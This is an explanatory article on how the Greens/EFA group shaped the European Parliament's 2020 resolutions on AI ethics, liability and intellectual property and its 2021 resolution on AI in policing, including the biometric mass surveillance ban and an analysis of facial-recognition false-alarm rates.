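# The Greens/EFA group and the European Parliament's AI resolutions of 2020 and 2021

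## What were these resolutions, and who spoke for the Greens/EFA on them?

The Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA) is a political group in the European Parliament, the directly elected chamber of the European Union. In 2020 and 2021 it consisted of green parties, regionalist parties and a few members elected from Pirate parties, which campaign on digital rights. In those years Parliament adopted four resolutions on artificial intelligence that the group contributed to. Three, adopted on 20 October 2020, cover the ethics of AI, civil liability for the damage it causes, and intellectual property. The fourth, adopted on 6 October 2021, covers the use of AI by police and courts.

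Parliament uses resolutions to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, what it wants before a legislative proposal exists, or what it thinks of one that does. These four resolutions are not laws. The Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation, and Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then amend and adopt it. At the time of the first three votes, the Commission was preparing the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It published its proposal in April 2021, before the fourth vote.

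### How Parliament writes a resolution

Work on a resolution begins in a committee, which appoints one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts the report and leads the negotiations on it. Each of the other political groups can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the report and negotiate on the group's behalf. On liability, for example, the committee on legal affairs (JURI) worked from the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, dated 4 May 2020.

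Members then table amendments. Other committees interested in the subject send opinions, which are lists of suggestions for the committee in charge, and members also amend the drafts of those opinions. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's files in searchable form, lists 588 amendments on liability across all the committees involved, 348 on criminal law, and 1,489 on ethics, where seven committees sent opinions.

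Many amendments overlap, so the rapporteur and the shadows merge them into compromise texts, which supply much of the final wording. There is little public record of these negotiations, but the resulting texts are sometimes available. Patrick Breyer, the Greens/EFA shadow on the criminal law report, has its final compromises on his website (European Parliament, 2021). The committee votes on the compromises, any remaining amendments and the report as a whole. JURI held these votes for its three reports in one week, approving the compromises on a Monday and the reports on Thursday 1 October 2020, according to the European Parliament's press release *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*.

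The report then goes to the plenary, the sitting of all members. There the groups can table new amendments and ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph or even half of one. Once the plenary adopts it, the report becomes a resolution of Parliament.

### Two requests for a law, two statements of opinion

The ethics and liability texts are legislative initiative reports, marked INL in Parliament's file numbers. They rest on Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows Parliament to ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. Both came with a draft of the law Parliament wanted. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), for instance, has an annex with the "text of the legislative proposal requested". The intellectual property and criminal-law texts are ordinary own-initiative reports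 (INI), which contain findings and requests but no draft law.

According to *The European Parliament as legislator*, an INI needs a simple majority of the members present, while an INL needs an absolute majority of all members. Parliament had 705 seats at the time, so an absolute majority was 353 votes. The ethics and liability resolutions easily exceeded that, with 559 and 626 votes in favour. The criminal-law resolution was far more contested, but its 377 votes would also have been enough for an absolute majority.

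They also oblige the Commission to different things. After an INI, it has three months to inform Parliament of what it has done about each specific request, including those it has not followed. After an INL it must likewise reply within three months, and must then present a proposal within a year or put one in its next annual work programme. If it decides against a proposal, it has to give reasons. These duties came from a 2010 agreement between the two institutions, under which the Commission could take four months on complex subjects, as Agence Europe's *Commission will have to respond to MEPs' resolutions* (2010) reported at the time. (Parliament approved a revision of the agreement in March 2026.)

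The criminal-law resolution of October 2021 was an INI, so the Commission only had to tell Parliament how it was following up. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, wrote after the vote that the Commission had three months to announce a law on police AI or explain why it would not, but that is roughly the duty attached to an INL.

It is less clear how much the INL label mattered in practice. The European Parliament's *Parliament's right of initiative* summarises a 2022 resolution in which Parliament complained that most of its legislative initiative reports since 2011 had not led to appropriate proposals. Paulo Rangel, who drafted the resolution, thought that the Commission then in office, under Ursula von der Leyen, almost always reacted in good time, and Bion's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament* lists AI among the examples. However, a prompt reaction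 did not necessarily mean a proposal on Parliament's terms. Maurer and Wolf (2020), in a study for Parliament, thought that observers widely underestimated own-initiative reports in general. The argument for taking them seriously is that they reach the Commission before it has fixed its own text.

### From the White Paper to October 2021

- 19 February 2020: the Commission publishes its White Paper on AI, a consultation document that sets out options for regulation.
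- 20 February 2020: the committee on civil liberties and justice (LIBE) holds a hearing on AI in criminal law, which the European Parliament (2021) later cites in the preamble to its resolution.
- 24 April 2020: JURI publishes its draft on intellectual property, a date that the law firm CMS gives in CMS's *European Commission must address intellectual property and AI*. The liability draft follows on 4 May.
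- 1 October 2020: JURI adopts the reports on ethics, liability and intellectual property.
- 20 October 2020: the plenary adopts all three.
- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 29 June 2021: LIBE backs the criminal-law report by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities* reported.
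- 6 October 2021: Parliament adopts the criminal-law resolution.

The last of these votes came after the Commission proposed the AI Act but well before Parliament settled its own position on it, in June 2023. Computer Weekly noted that the resolution was not legally binding, but reported that European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties organisations, thought it could still influence the debate on the Act.

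Members wrote their amendments to LIBE's draft criminal-law report more than seven months before the Commission published its AI Act proposal. The minutes of a committee meeting on 2 September 2020 already list both the draft and the amendments (European Parliament, 2020). Only the compromises and the votes came after the proposal. Where a Greens/EFA amendment to this report resembles a later demand on the AI Act, it therefore cannot have been a reaction to the proposal.

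Parliament also adopted resolutions on automated decision-making and consumers (February 2020), on military and civil uses of AI (January 2021), and on AI in education, culture and the audiovisual sector (May 2021).

### The rapporteurs and the group's negotiators

None of the four reports had a Greens/EFA rapporteur. Two had rapporteurs from the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group; one from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group; and one from the liberal Renew Europe group. The table lists votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. The plenary result for intellectual property comes from the European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020).

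| Report | Rapporteur | Committee vote | Plenary vote | Greens/EFA shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, 2020/2012(INL) | Ibán García del Blanco (S&D, Spain) | JURI, 20–0–4 | 559–44–88 | Sergey Lagodinsky |
| Liability, 2020/2014(INL) | Axel Voss (EPP, Germany) | JURI, 23–0–1 | 626–25–40 | Sergey Lagodinsky |
| Intellectual property, 2020/2015(INI) | Stéphane Séjourné (Renew, France) | JURI, 19–3–2 | 612–66–12 | Patrick Breyer |
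| Criminal law, 2020/2016(INI) | Petar Vitanov (S&D, Bulgaria) | LIBE, 36–24–6 | 377–248–62 | Patrick Breyer |

Vitanov inherited the criminal-law report. In September 2020 another Socialist, Tudor Ciuhodaru, still held it.

The Greens/EFA had around 70 members in these years, about a tenth of Parliament. Four of them were Pirates: Breyer from Germany, and Marcel Kolaja, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa from the Czech Republic. They took posts on the group's behalf but had their own parties and programme.

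Lagodinsky, a German Green, had the widest brief. He was shadow rapporteur on ethics and liability in JURI and on LIBE's opinion on ethics, which Parltrack lists under *16 Shadow opinions of Sergey LAGODINSKY*.

Alexandra Geese, also a German Green, had a stronger position on the ethics report than a member who only tables amendments. She was rapporteur for the opinion of the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO), so she wrote its first draft and led the talks on it. IMCO was also an "associated committee" on the report. Under Parliament's rules, the committee in charge must accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote where they fall within the associated committee's exclusive competence. Geese also tabled many amendments, and Parltrack's *195 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/2012(INL)* would make up about 13% of all those on the file.

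Pirate MEPs led the group's work on the criminal-law report. Breyer was the group's shadow rapporteur in LIBE and on JURI's opinion, and tabled 38 amendments, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2016(INI)*. Kolaja wrote IMCO's opinion. He also shadowed IMCO's opinion on liability, and Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2015(INI)* lists 28 amendments by Breyer on intellectual property.

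This division of labour makes it harder to identify "the group's position". The four Pirate members, out of some 70 in the group, supplied the lead negotiator on two of the four reports. On the criminal law report, they provided the shadow rapporteur in the lead committee and also wrote an opinion. Greens/EFA amendments on those two files may primarily reflect Pirate policy, so other evidence, chiefly votes, is needed to show that the Greens shared it.

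### How to read amendments, votes and press statements

Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2012(INL)* includes number 159, a request that the Commission propose a ban on AI for mass surveillance. The amendment shows what Breyer wanted in 2020, but individual members can table amendments in committee without their group's approval. It would be stronger evidence of the Greens/EFA's position if the group had tabled it in plenary under its own name, or if its members had voted for it as a bloc.

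Comparing an amendment with the final text can also show where a passage came from. Geese's first amendment in IMCO referred to "serious concerns" that EU law "is not fit for purpose" for dealing with the risks of AI, and listed consumer, data protection, product safety and market surveillance law. A recital in the JURI report repeats this list and adds employment and anti-discrimination law, but uses the milder wording that these laws "may no longer be fit for purpose". The similarity is too close to be chance. The comparison can't show how hard anyone had to fight for the passage, or whether Geese gave up something in return, because those exchanges took place among the negotiators.

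A roll-call vote records each member's choice by name, which shows what the group was prepared to accept. When JURI adopted the ethics report, Breyer and Marie Toussaint, a French Green, voted in favour. Lagodinsky, who had negotiated the text, did not vote, so a committee record may not show even the shadow rapporteur's view of the result. Votes on whole reports also reveal less than roll calls on single paragraphs and amendments, because members who dislike a small part of a text will usually still vote for it. Parltrack lists eleven plenary roll calls on ethics and six on criminal law, but for liability it lists only the vote on the whole resolution, so the group's position there has to be judged mainly from the amendments.

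Press statements show what a press office chose to emphasize. Parliament's release on the JURI votes, for example, highlighted human oversight, strict liability for high-risk AI and protection for patents, but left out the limits on biometric recognition that the ethics text also contained. A political group's press office is selective in the same way, and has the added motive of claiming credit. The Greens/EFA's statements therefore show which points the group wanted the public to associate with it, but they are a poor guide to who got those points into the text.

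## What rules did the group want in October 2020 on ethics, liability and intellectual property?

On ethics, the Greens/EFA negotiators wanted a binding EU law in which duties grew with the harm a system could do. Parliament asked for a binding law, but one whose main duties covered only a closed list of high-risk uses. On liability, Parliament adopted a scheme by Axel Voss, the centre-right rapporteur, in which the group's influence is hard to identify. On intellectual property, Breyer opposed a plan to give copyright to works made by AI, and most of that plan was dropped.

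### Ethics: duties for many systems or only for the riskiest?

The report by the rapporteur, Ibán García del Blanco, already included a draft regulation, so Lagodinsky did not have to persuade him that AI needed a law. The amendments in Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2020/2012(INL)* are mostly about how far that law should reach, and many also appear under Geese's name. Parltrack runs deleted and inserted words together, so Lagodinsky's entirely new paragraphs are the safest evidence.

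Lagodinsky thought the ethics guidelines published by the Commission's expert group in 2019 were a good starting point but "not enough to ensure that businesses act fairly". JURI kept the point and most of the wording in the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), the report it sent to the plenary. He had less success against soft law, meaning guidance that nobody can enforce. In LIBE he seems to have tried to delete a sentence recommending soft law wherever legislation would be premature, but JURI's report still has that sentence. The report also includes a request to avoid over-regulation and close only existing loopholes, which is narrower than what the group wanted.

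The largest difference was over risk. Lagodinsky and Geese proposed a scale on which systems in the lowest category would have no duties beyond existing law and higher categories would have increasing duties. A system could not be in the lowest category if it might harm someone, violate their rights, affect their access to resources or make it harder for them to take part in society. Geese's version for IMCO, which is also on Parltrack, would have made systems in the highest category illegal. IMCO's opinion kept the scale but left out the illegal category and narrowed "resources" to public benefits.

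JURI did not adopt the scale. Its report has two classes, high-risk and everything else, and the specific duties in the requested law apply only to high-risk systems. The annex contains an "exhaustive and cumulative" list of sectors and uses, so a system is high-risk only if both its sector and its use are listed. The sectors are employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, parts of the public sector, defence and security, and finance. The uses include recruitment, grading students, granting loans, medical treatment, automated driving and political campaigns.

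A program that a private landlord uses to rank applicants for a flat affects access to housing, so on Lagodinsky's scale it could not be in the lowest category, and someone would have extra duties. But housing is not one of JURI's listed sectors, and choosing tenants is not one of its listed uses, so the program would only have to meet the general principles for all AI, such as respect for human dignity and existing law. The same is probably true of software that monitors employees, because employment is a listed sector but recruitment is the only listed use that clearly belongs to it. Political campaigns, by contrast, are a listed use without an obvious sector.

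One argument for the list is that a company can look up whether it has duties, whereas "access to resources" could cover a great many systems. The Commission would also have had to update the list regularly, but an update would usually come only after somebody had noticed the harm. The draft law also contains general criteria for high risk, including how severe the harm could be, and it is unclear what would happen if these conflicted with the list.

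The European Parliament report requires an "impartial, regulated and external" assessment of whether a system is high-risk. The group shared this demand, but the phrase was apparently already in García del Blanco's draft. Lagodinsky's change would have extended the assessment to whether a system bore any risk at all. JURI kept it limited to high risk and assigned it to a national supervisory authority, which would also check compliance and issue a certificate.

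Lagodinsky also wanted human rights impact assessments before anyone used a high- or medium-risk system. They were to cover effects on individuals, society and its institutions, and to set out steps to reduce the harm. JURI took up the idea for public authorities only. It appears in a paragraph of the resolution and in a recital of the requested law (the introductory part, which explains a law's purpose), but no article requires the assessments. The group raised this demand again in the negotiations on the AI Act.

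### Source code, an EU agency and the environment

An authority may need to see how developers built a system in order to check it. Lagodinsky therefore wanted developers and deployers to place source code, development tools and data in a mandatory legal deposit whenever a risk assessment called for it. JURI instead asked developers and deployers of high-risk systems to hand such material to public authorities "when strictly necessary", with full respect for intellectual property and trade secrets. The only remnant of the deposit proposal is a remark that national libraries, which collect copies of publications, offer an example.

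People who depend on advanced medical devices need someone to maintain and update the devices if the manufacturer stops, and this one practical reason for the deposit remained in JURI's text. Lagodinsky wanted independent bodies to keep the means to do this work, while JURI asked for "due consideration" of the need.

The proposal on publicly funded AI grew weaker during the negotiations. Lagodinsky and Geese thought the code, non-personal data and trained models of publicly funded systems "should be public by default". IMCO's opinion changed this to "could be public by default upon agreement with the developer". In JURI's report, "consideration could be given to the possibility" of this, still with the developer's agreement, so a company that took public money would have been under little pressure to publish its code.

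Lagodinsky also proposed a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate decisions on discrimination and other breaches and make it easier for people to contest harm. García del Blanco, the rapporteur, wanted an agency too, and his explanatory statement still mentions one, but the articles of the draft law leave coordination to the Commission "and/or" other EU bodies. A centre of expertise that Lagodinsky had wanted to attach to the agency was kept even without the agency. Geese had asked for diversity in the leadership of any EU structure because of the effects of algorithmic systems on women and minorities. JURI kept her request but called those effects "possible".

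The group got more of what it wanted on the environment, partly because the draft already had similar aims. García del Blanco's draft seems to have already covered harm over a system's whole life and supply chain. Lagodinsky wanted developers and users to remedy that harm as well as minimise it, and JURI agreed. The requested law would require authorities to assess the energy use, waste and carbon footprint of every high-risk system. For AI in general, the resolution provides only for an evaluation that authorities "could" make "where relevant and appropriate". A paragraph on using tax and public procurement to support AI for climate problems follows the group's amendment almost word for word.

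Lagodinsky's request for binding rules on transparency reports from companies does not appear in JURI's report at all.

The group still supported the report in committee despite these losses. Nobody in JURI voted against it, and the four members who abstained were Gunnar Beck, Jean-Paul Garraud and Gilles Lebreton of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, and Manon Aubry of the Left. All five Greens/EFA members who voted on Geese's opinion in IMCO had supported it, and it passed by 39 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

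Parltrack lists plenary roll calls on six amendments and on parts of two articles before the final vote, so the resolution may differ from JURI's text in places. The final totals are not broken down by group, but the Greens/EFA cannot have opposed the resolution as a bloc. Only 44 members voted against it, while at least about 55 of the group's roughly 70 members took part, since at most 14 members of Parliament missed the vote. Some of the group may have abstained.

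### Liability: who pays when an AI system does damage?

Voss's scheme is mainly about operators, roughly the people or companies that run an AI system. According to a summary republished by Parltrack, the version that Parliament adopted divides AI into the same two classes as the ethics report. It again relies on an exhaustive list of high-risk systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months.

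For a high-risk system, the operator would be strictly liable. An injured person would not have to show that the operator had done anything wrong, and the operator could not escape by showing that it had been careful. It would need liability insurance, much as a car owner does. In return, there would be a ceiling on what it might have to pay:

| Kind of damage | Maximum compensation | Time limit for claims |
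|---|---|---|
| Death, or harm to health or physical integrity | €2 million | 30 years |
| Damage to property, or significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss | €1 million | 10 years |

Operators of all other systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they were not. Parliament also wanted the Commission to revise the Product Liability Directive, the EU law on compensation for damage from defective products.

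Lagodinsky tabled 110 amendments to Voss's draft, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2020/2014(INL)*. The first added a reference to Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers consumer protection. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), cites that article. This is a small gain at most, because a citation in a preamble does not create a right to compensation.

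Kolaja, who followed the file in IMCO, was more concerned with proof. In one of the 12 amendments in Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2014(INL)*, he pointed out that complex AI can make it nearly impossible to prove fault or damage. The adopted scheme partly addresses this, since the injured person does not have to prove fault. They would presumably still have to show that the system caused the damage, which could be just as hard. Kolaja also wanted the EU to update its product safety law together with its liability law, so that the safety rules did not fall behind.

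Lagodinsky's ethics amendments suggest another difference with Voss. He wanted everyone in the development and supply chain to be legally accountable, and he wanted legislation to cover harm to groups and society as well as individuals. JURI accepted both points in the ethics report. The report's definition of harm includes loss of privacy and undue restriction of a person's choices.

Voss's liability scheme covers a narrower range of harm than JURI's ethics text. If a biased system wrongly flagged someone as a likely fraudster, causing distress but no measurable financial loss, that could count as harm under the ethics text, but the person would receive no compensation under the liability scheme. The plenary considered both texts on the same day and voted separately on some passages of the ethics text, including its definition of harm.

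The votes show that the group was willing to accept the scheme, but not which parts it disliked. Nobody in JURI voted against the report. After the plenary debate on 19 October, only 25 members voted against the resolution the next day, too few for the group to have opposed it as a bloc. The votes are not good evidence that the group was responsible for strict liability, compulsory insurance or any other main feature.

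### Intellectual property: should AI-generated works have copyright?

In his draft, Stéphane Séjourné wanted Parliament to consider protecting AI-generated technical and artistic creations to encourage their production. He thought copyright could cover some of these works. The rights would go to the person who lawfully prepared and published the work, unless the designer of the technology had reserved them.

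Breyer's amendment, which Parltrack prints mixed up with the draft it was meant to replace, took the opposite position. He argued that copyright in continental Europe protects an expression of the author's personality and that only a natural person can be an author, so anything a machine produced should have no copyright. He also argued that many authors are already badly paid and that a new category of protected works would compete with them.

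I find the legal argument stronger than the economic one. Without copyright, companies would have less reason to produce such works in bulk, but anyone could copy them for free, and free works may also compete with human authors.

In the adopted resolution, Parliament still wanted intellectual property law to protect technical creations generated by AI, to encourage investment. But it thought that works a machine produces autonomously might not qualify for copyright, because originality depends on a natural person and intellectual creation on the author's personality. It left room for common EU rules in case such works did qualify. Parliament's reasoning on copyright is close to Breyer's, though he had ruled copyright out altogether. Other members may have made the same argument, so the resemblance does not prove that his amendment was the cause.

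Breyer also opposed exclusive rights over data, rejected the concept of data ownership, and wanted wider access to non-personal data. The 1996 Database Directive gives the makers of databases a special right over their contents, even when there is nothing creative about them. Breyer cited a 2005 Commission evaluation, which he read as showing that this right had reduced the number of databases produced in Europe, and encouraged the Commission to repeal the directive. The draft mentioned only a possible revision, and Parliament went no further.

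Breyer argued for access partly as a way to reduce bias in AI. Developers train AI using text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. He argued that developers who fear copyright claims choose material that is out of copyright or freely licensed, because it is easy to get and legally safe. This skews their training data, which may bias the system. He wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to mining and allow more flexible use of protected material.

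This plausibly explains one source of bias, but more data does not help if the new data contains the same prejudices. Lagodinsky and Geese addressed that problem more directly in their ethics amendments, asking for rules on how representative training data must be and on removing bias from it.

Breyer's most far-reaching request was that authorities have access to code and data for enforcement, and that the public have it too for certain high-risk systems, such as those that governments use on citizens. He did not want intellectual property to limit this access. The ethics report instead makes access to source code subject to intellectual property rights and trade secrets. The group's demands on access were consistent across the two files, and JURI's ethics text met neither in full.

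In the plenary vote on intellectual property, 66 MEPs voted against, about as many as the Greens/EFA group had members, so the group could have voted against as a bloc. Without a breakdown by group, the totals do not show whether the Greens shared Breyer's positions.

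## How did a ban on biometric mass surveillance get into the October 2021 resolution?

Patrick Breyer wrote the core of the ban in June 2020, and Parliament adopted it about fifteen months later with few changes. In between, he and Sergey Lagodinsky tried and failed to get a similar ban into the ethics resolution. "Biometric mass surveillance" is the Greens/EFA's term for scanning the faces or other physical features of people in public places without suspecting any of them individually.

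### The bans proposed in 2020

Lagodinsky's most ambitious attempt was amendment 87 to LIBE's opinion on the ethics report. The draft opinion noted that AI could improve public safety in policing and border control. He wanted to replace this with a list of bans, which Parltrack reproduces. They covered:

- mass surveillance in publicly accessible places, by public authorities or private companies, including with biometric technology;
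- the use of AI alone to decide who gets essential public services, such as social security;
- systems that claim to recognise emotions, behaviour or traits such as ethnicity and disability, when providers of essential services use them;
- general scoring of residents;
- autonomous weapons, and other systems that select targets for lethal force.

Amendment 159 in JURI, which Parltrack lists under both Lagodinsky and Breyer, called for a ban on AI for mass surveillance and on any use of biometric technology by private actors in public spaces. In a separate amendment, Lagodinsky proposed limiting public authorities to facial recognition that was voluntary, targeted, temporary and subject to court review. If "voluntary" meant that people had to agree to a scan, the police could hardly have used the technology to look for suspects.

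In the culture committee, too, one amendment listed on Parltrack would have banned facial recognition in public spaces because it could harm journalists' work.

Parliament accepted limits on biometric recognition but no ban. According to Parltrack, Breyer had wanted the principles of the requested law to include "limitations to the use of biometric recognition". The summary of the adopted resolution has almost the same phrase, but none of the principles it lists is a ban on mass surveillance.

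The Left group, then called GUE/NGL, also wanted to stop the technology. Its *AI* (2020), an explainer from the month of the vote, called for a Europe-wide ban or moratorium (a suspension until certain conditions are met) on facial recognition in public spaces. It mainly objected that the software misidentified women and people who are not white more often than others. The group's proposal for a moratorium failed in the plenary vote on the ethics resolution. Parltrack gives no breakdown by group, so it is unclear how the Greens/EFA voted on the proposal.

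The idea had more success three months later, in Parliament's January 2021 resolution on military and civil uses of AI, which passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. *European Parliament Guidelines Call for Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2021), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC, reported that Parliament had proposed a moratorium in public and semi-public spaces. *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*, the article in the trade publication Biometric Update that reported the vote figures, described Parliament's request more cautiously, as its title suggests.

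### From Breyer's amendment to paragraph 31

Breyer tabled his ban twice, as amendment 63 to JURI's opinion on the criminal-law report, dated 25 June 2020, and as part of amendment 111 to LIBE's draft, dated 20 July. Both are on Parltrack. He asked the Commission to impose the ban through legislation and other means, including, "if necessary", infringement proceedings, the legal action it takes against a member state that breaks EU law. The Commission could therefore have acted against some uses without waiting for a new law. Breyer thought many surveillance tools used outside the EU would already be illegal inside it.

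LIBE's draft already mentioned the importance of banning AI applications that would lead to mass surveillance. Breyer turned this into a request to a specific institution, applied it to biometric data and added a demand to stop funding.

The committee's compromise text of June 2021 kept most of his wording. It is the same in substance as paragraph 31 of the European Parliament's resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), so the table groups them together.

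| Part of the request | Breyer's amendments, 2020 | Committee and adopted texts, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What to ban | "any biometric processing of personal data" | "any processing of biometric data, including facial images" |
| For what purpose | "law enforcement purposes" | same |
| With what result | "leads to mass surveillance" | same |
| Where | "public spaces" | "publicly accessible spaces" |
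| What to stop funding | biometric research or deployment that "could contribute to mass surveillance" | biometric research, deployment or programmes "likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance" |

The new wording of the ban is slightly clearer, because it names facial images and because "publicly accessible" more obviously includes privately owned places such as shopping centres. The funding demand became weaker, because much research could contribute to mass surveillance without being likely to result in it.

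LIBE also put the ban in a paragraph about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded "smart lie-detection system" for travellers, which researchers tested in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. The committee left out a sentence from Breyer's July amendment that would have limited data collection and monitoring to people suspected of committing or preparing a crime.

The similarities are too close to be a coincidence. They include the qualification "leads to mass surveillance", which Breyer had used from the start, so opponents did not add it to weaken the ban.

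He also wanted AI used by police and courts to count as high-risk "in all cases". Parliament limited this to systems that could significantly affect people's lives, although it did want biometric identification by police and courts always to count as high-risk.

Breyer also wanted a ban on AI for "the assistance of judicial systems and of judicial decisions", but Parliament asked only for a ban on AI "for proposing judicial decisions". Under that wording, a judge could use AI to search for earlier cases, which Parliament praised as useful, but not to draft a verdict.

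He wanted the authorities to publish their source code and error rates. Parliament kept the demand to publish error rates but replaced public access to the code with access for the police, the courts and independent auditors. It also recommended open-source software "where possible".

The moratorium on police facial recognition was already in LIBE's draft and did not come from Breyer. He seems to have wanted to replace it with a paragraph about Clearview AI, a company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet. He may have thought that a moratorium implied the technology would be acceptable once it improved. LIBE kept the moratorium and dealt with Clearview separately.

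### The attempt to remove the ban

After LIBE approved the report, EPP members tabled three amendments for the plenary, which Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* describes. One would have replaced Parliament's opposition to predictive policing (the use of data to forecast crime) with advice to use it with "the utmost caution". Another would have replaced the moratorium with a call for better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight. The third would have allowed AI-enabled mass surveillance when it was "strictly necessary for very specific objectives", with a judge's prior approval and strict limits on place and time.

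On 4 October 2021, the day of the plenary debate, 25 members asked their colleagues to reject these changes. In their open letter, Breyer, Vitanov, Ernst and colleagues' *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2021), they called the EPP's safeguards a "fig leaf" for mass surveillance and warned that the amendments would set "a terrible precedent" for the negotiations on the AI Act. Thirteen of the signatories belonged to the Greens/EFA, five to the S&D, two to Renew and one to the Left, and the letter lists the other four as belonging to no group. None came from the EPP. The signatories included Brando Benifei, Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act. European Digital Rights and 39 other organisations sent their own letter.

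The next day, members voted 403 to 259, with 30 abstentions, against deleting the ban, according to *Historic moment*, a press statement Patrick Breyer put out that day. The text they kept was only a recommendation, as Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban* pointed out.

The whole resolution then passed with 377 votes in favour, so at least 26 members who had voted to keep the ban did not vote for the full text.

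The vote split mainly between the EPP and the groups to its left. Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, reported that the S&D, Renew and the Greens/EFA voted unanimously for the resolution, while all but seven EPP members voted against. MaltaToday's *EPP refuses call to ban public facial recognition systems for policing* also names the Left among the main supporters.

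The open letter and the group's vote for the resolution are much better evidence of a common Greens/EFA position than Breyer's amendments are. All four Pirates signed the letter, but so did nine other members of the group, including Lagodinsky, and then the whole group voted for the resolution. However, the attempt to delete the ban would have failed even if the group's roughly 70 members had stayed away.

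### What did Parliament ask for?

The resolution contains several separate demands on surveillance and profiling, and they differ in strength.

| Subject | Parliament's position | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric mass surveillance (paragraph 31) | Ban | Only for law enforcement purposes |
| Facial recognition that identifies people (27) | Moratorium until conditions are met | Only for law enforcement; exempts identifying victims of crime |
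| Automated recognition of "other human features" in public, such as gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice (26) | Permanent prohibition | Does not name faces |
| Predicting who is likely to commit a crime (24) | Parliament "opposes" police use of AI for this | Does not explicitly request a ban |
| Mass-scale scoring of individuals (32) | Supports a ban | Particularly concerned about scoring by public authorities |
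| Private face databases such as Clearview AI's (28) | Ban | Only for law enforcement |

The moratorium would end when technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards and democratic oversight, and there was evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate. Instead of that evidence, LIBE's draft had required "public trust", a condition that publicity could more easily satisfy.

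Oddly, Parliament wanted a permanent ban on recognising people by the way they walk, but only a conditional suspension of police facial recognition. Some press coverage missed the difference. Agence Europe's headline, *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021), matches neither provision. The Greens/EFA press release, *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), also overstated the result on predictive policing by claiming that the report called for a ban, when Parliament had only stated its opposition. That opposition may not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, rather than who will commit it.

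By 2021, a majority in Parliament therefore supported the ban on scoring that Lagodinsky had demanded in 2020. There was still no majority for his proposed ban on emotion recognition, although Parliament called the technology's scientific validity "contested".

The main weakness of paragraph 31 is that Parliament did not define "mass surveillance". If the police scanned every face at a railway station for two hours to find a kidnapped child, Breyer could argue that this was mass surveillance, because the cameras would process the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspected. An EPP member could reply that it was a targeted search for one child. The sentence that LIBE left out, limiting monitoring to suspects, would have given Breyer's side a clearer test.

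The definition is especially important because Parliament also held that mass surveillance with AI can never be necessary and proportionate. If a practice meets the definition, its benefits cannot justify it, so any dispute would be about whether it meets the definition. The ban is also narrower than the group's 2020 proposals in one respect, because it would not cover a supermarket that scanned its customers for its own purposes.

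### Is facial recognition wrong 99% of the time?

The Greens/EFA claimed in the press release after the vote that facial surveillance had "error rates of up to 99%". Breyer, Vitanov, Ernst and colleagues had written of "false alarm rates of up to 99%" in their open letter. The letter's wording is better, because the figure makes sense only as the share of alerts that are wrong, not as the share of all faces that the software misreads.

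These two figures can be far apart. In a hypothetical case, cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted by the police. The software wrongly matches 0.1% of the people who are not wanted and recognises 90% of those who are. The police receive about 100 false alerts and 9 correct ones, so about 92% of the alerts are wrong, even though the software was wrong about only 0.1% of the people it scanned.

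The result depends heavily on the rate of false matches:

| False match rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 9 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The top row is realistic for at least one system. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* reports that a test at Berlin's Südkreuz station wrongly flagged about one person in 200, or some 600 people a day. The share of alerts that are wrong also rises when wanted people are rarer. With a false match rate of 0.1% and only one wanted person in the crowd, about 99% of alerts would be wrong. The group's figure is therefore plausible for some systems, but calling it an "error rate" was misleading.

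Breyer had made the same point more carefully in one of his amendments, warning that even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. Parliament adopted the amendment almost word for word.

A false alert does not necessarily lead to a false arrest, since an officer can compare the two pictures before stopping anyone. As the bottom row shows, the argument also gets much weaker if the software improves. The signatories also argued that the software was significantly less accurate for some groups, such as African American women, and that people who feel constantly watched cannot freely stand up for their rights. The last argument does not depend on errors, and a system that recognised everyone correctly might make the problem worse.

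### The dispute with the EPP and the Commission

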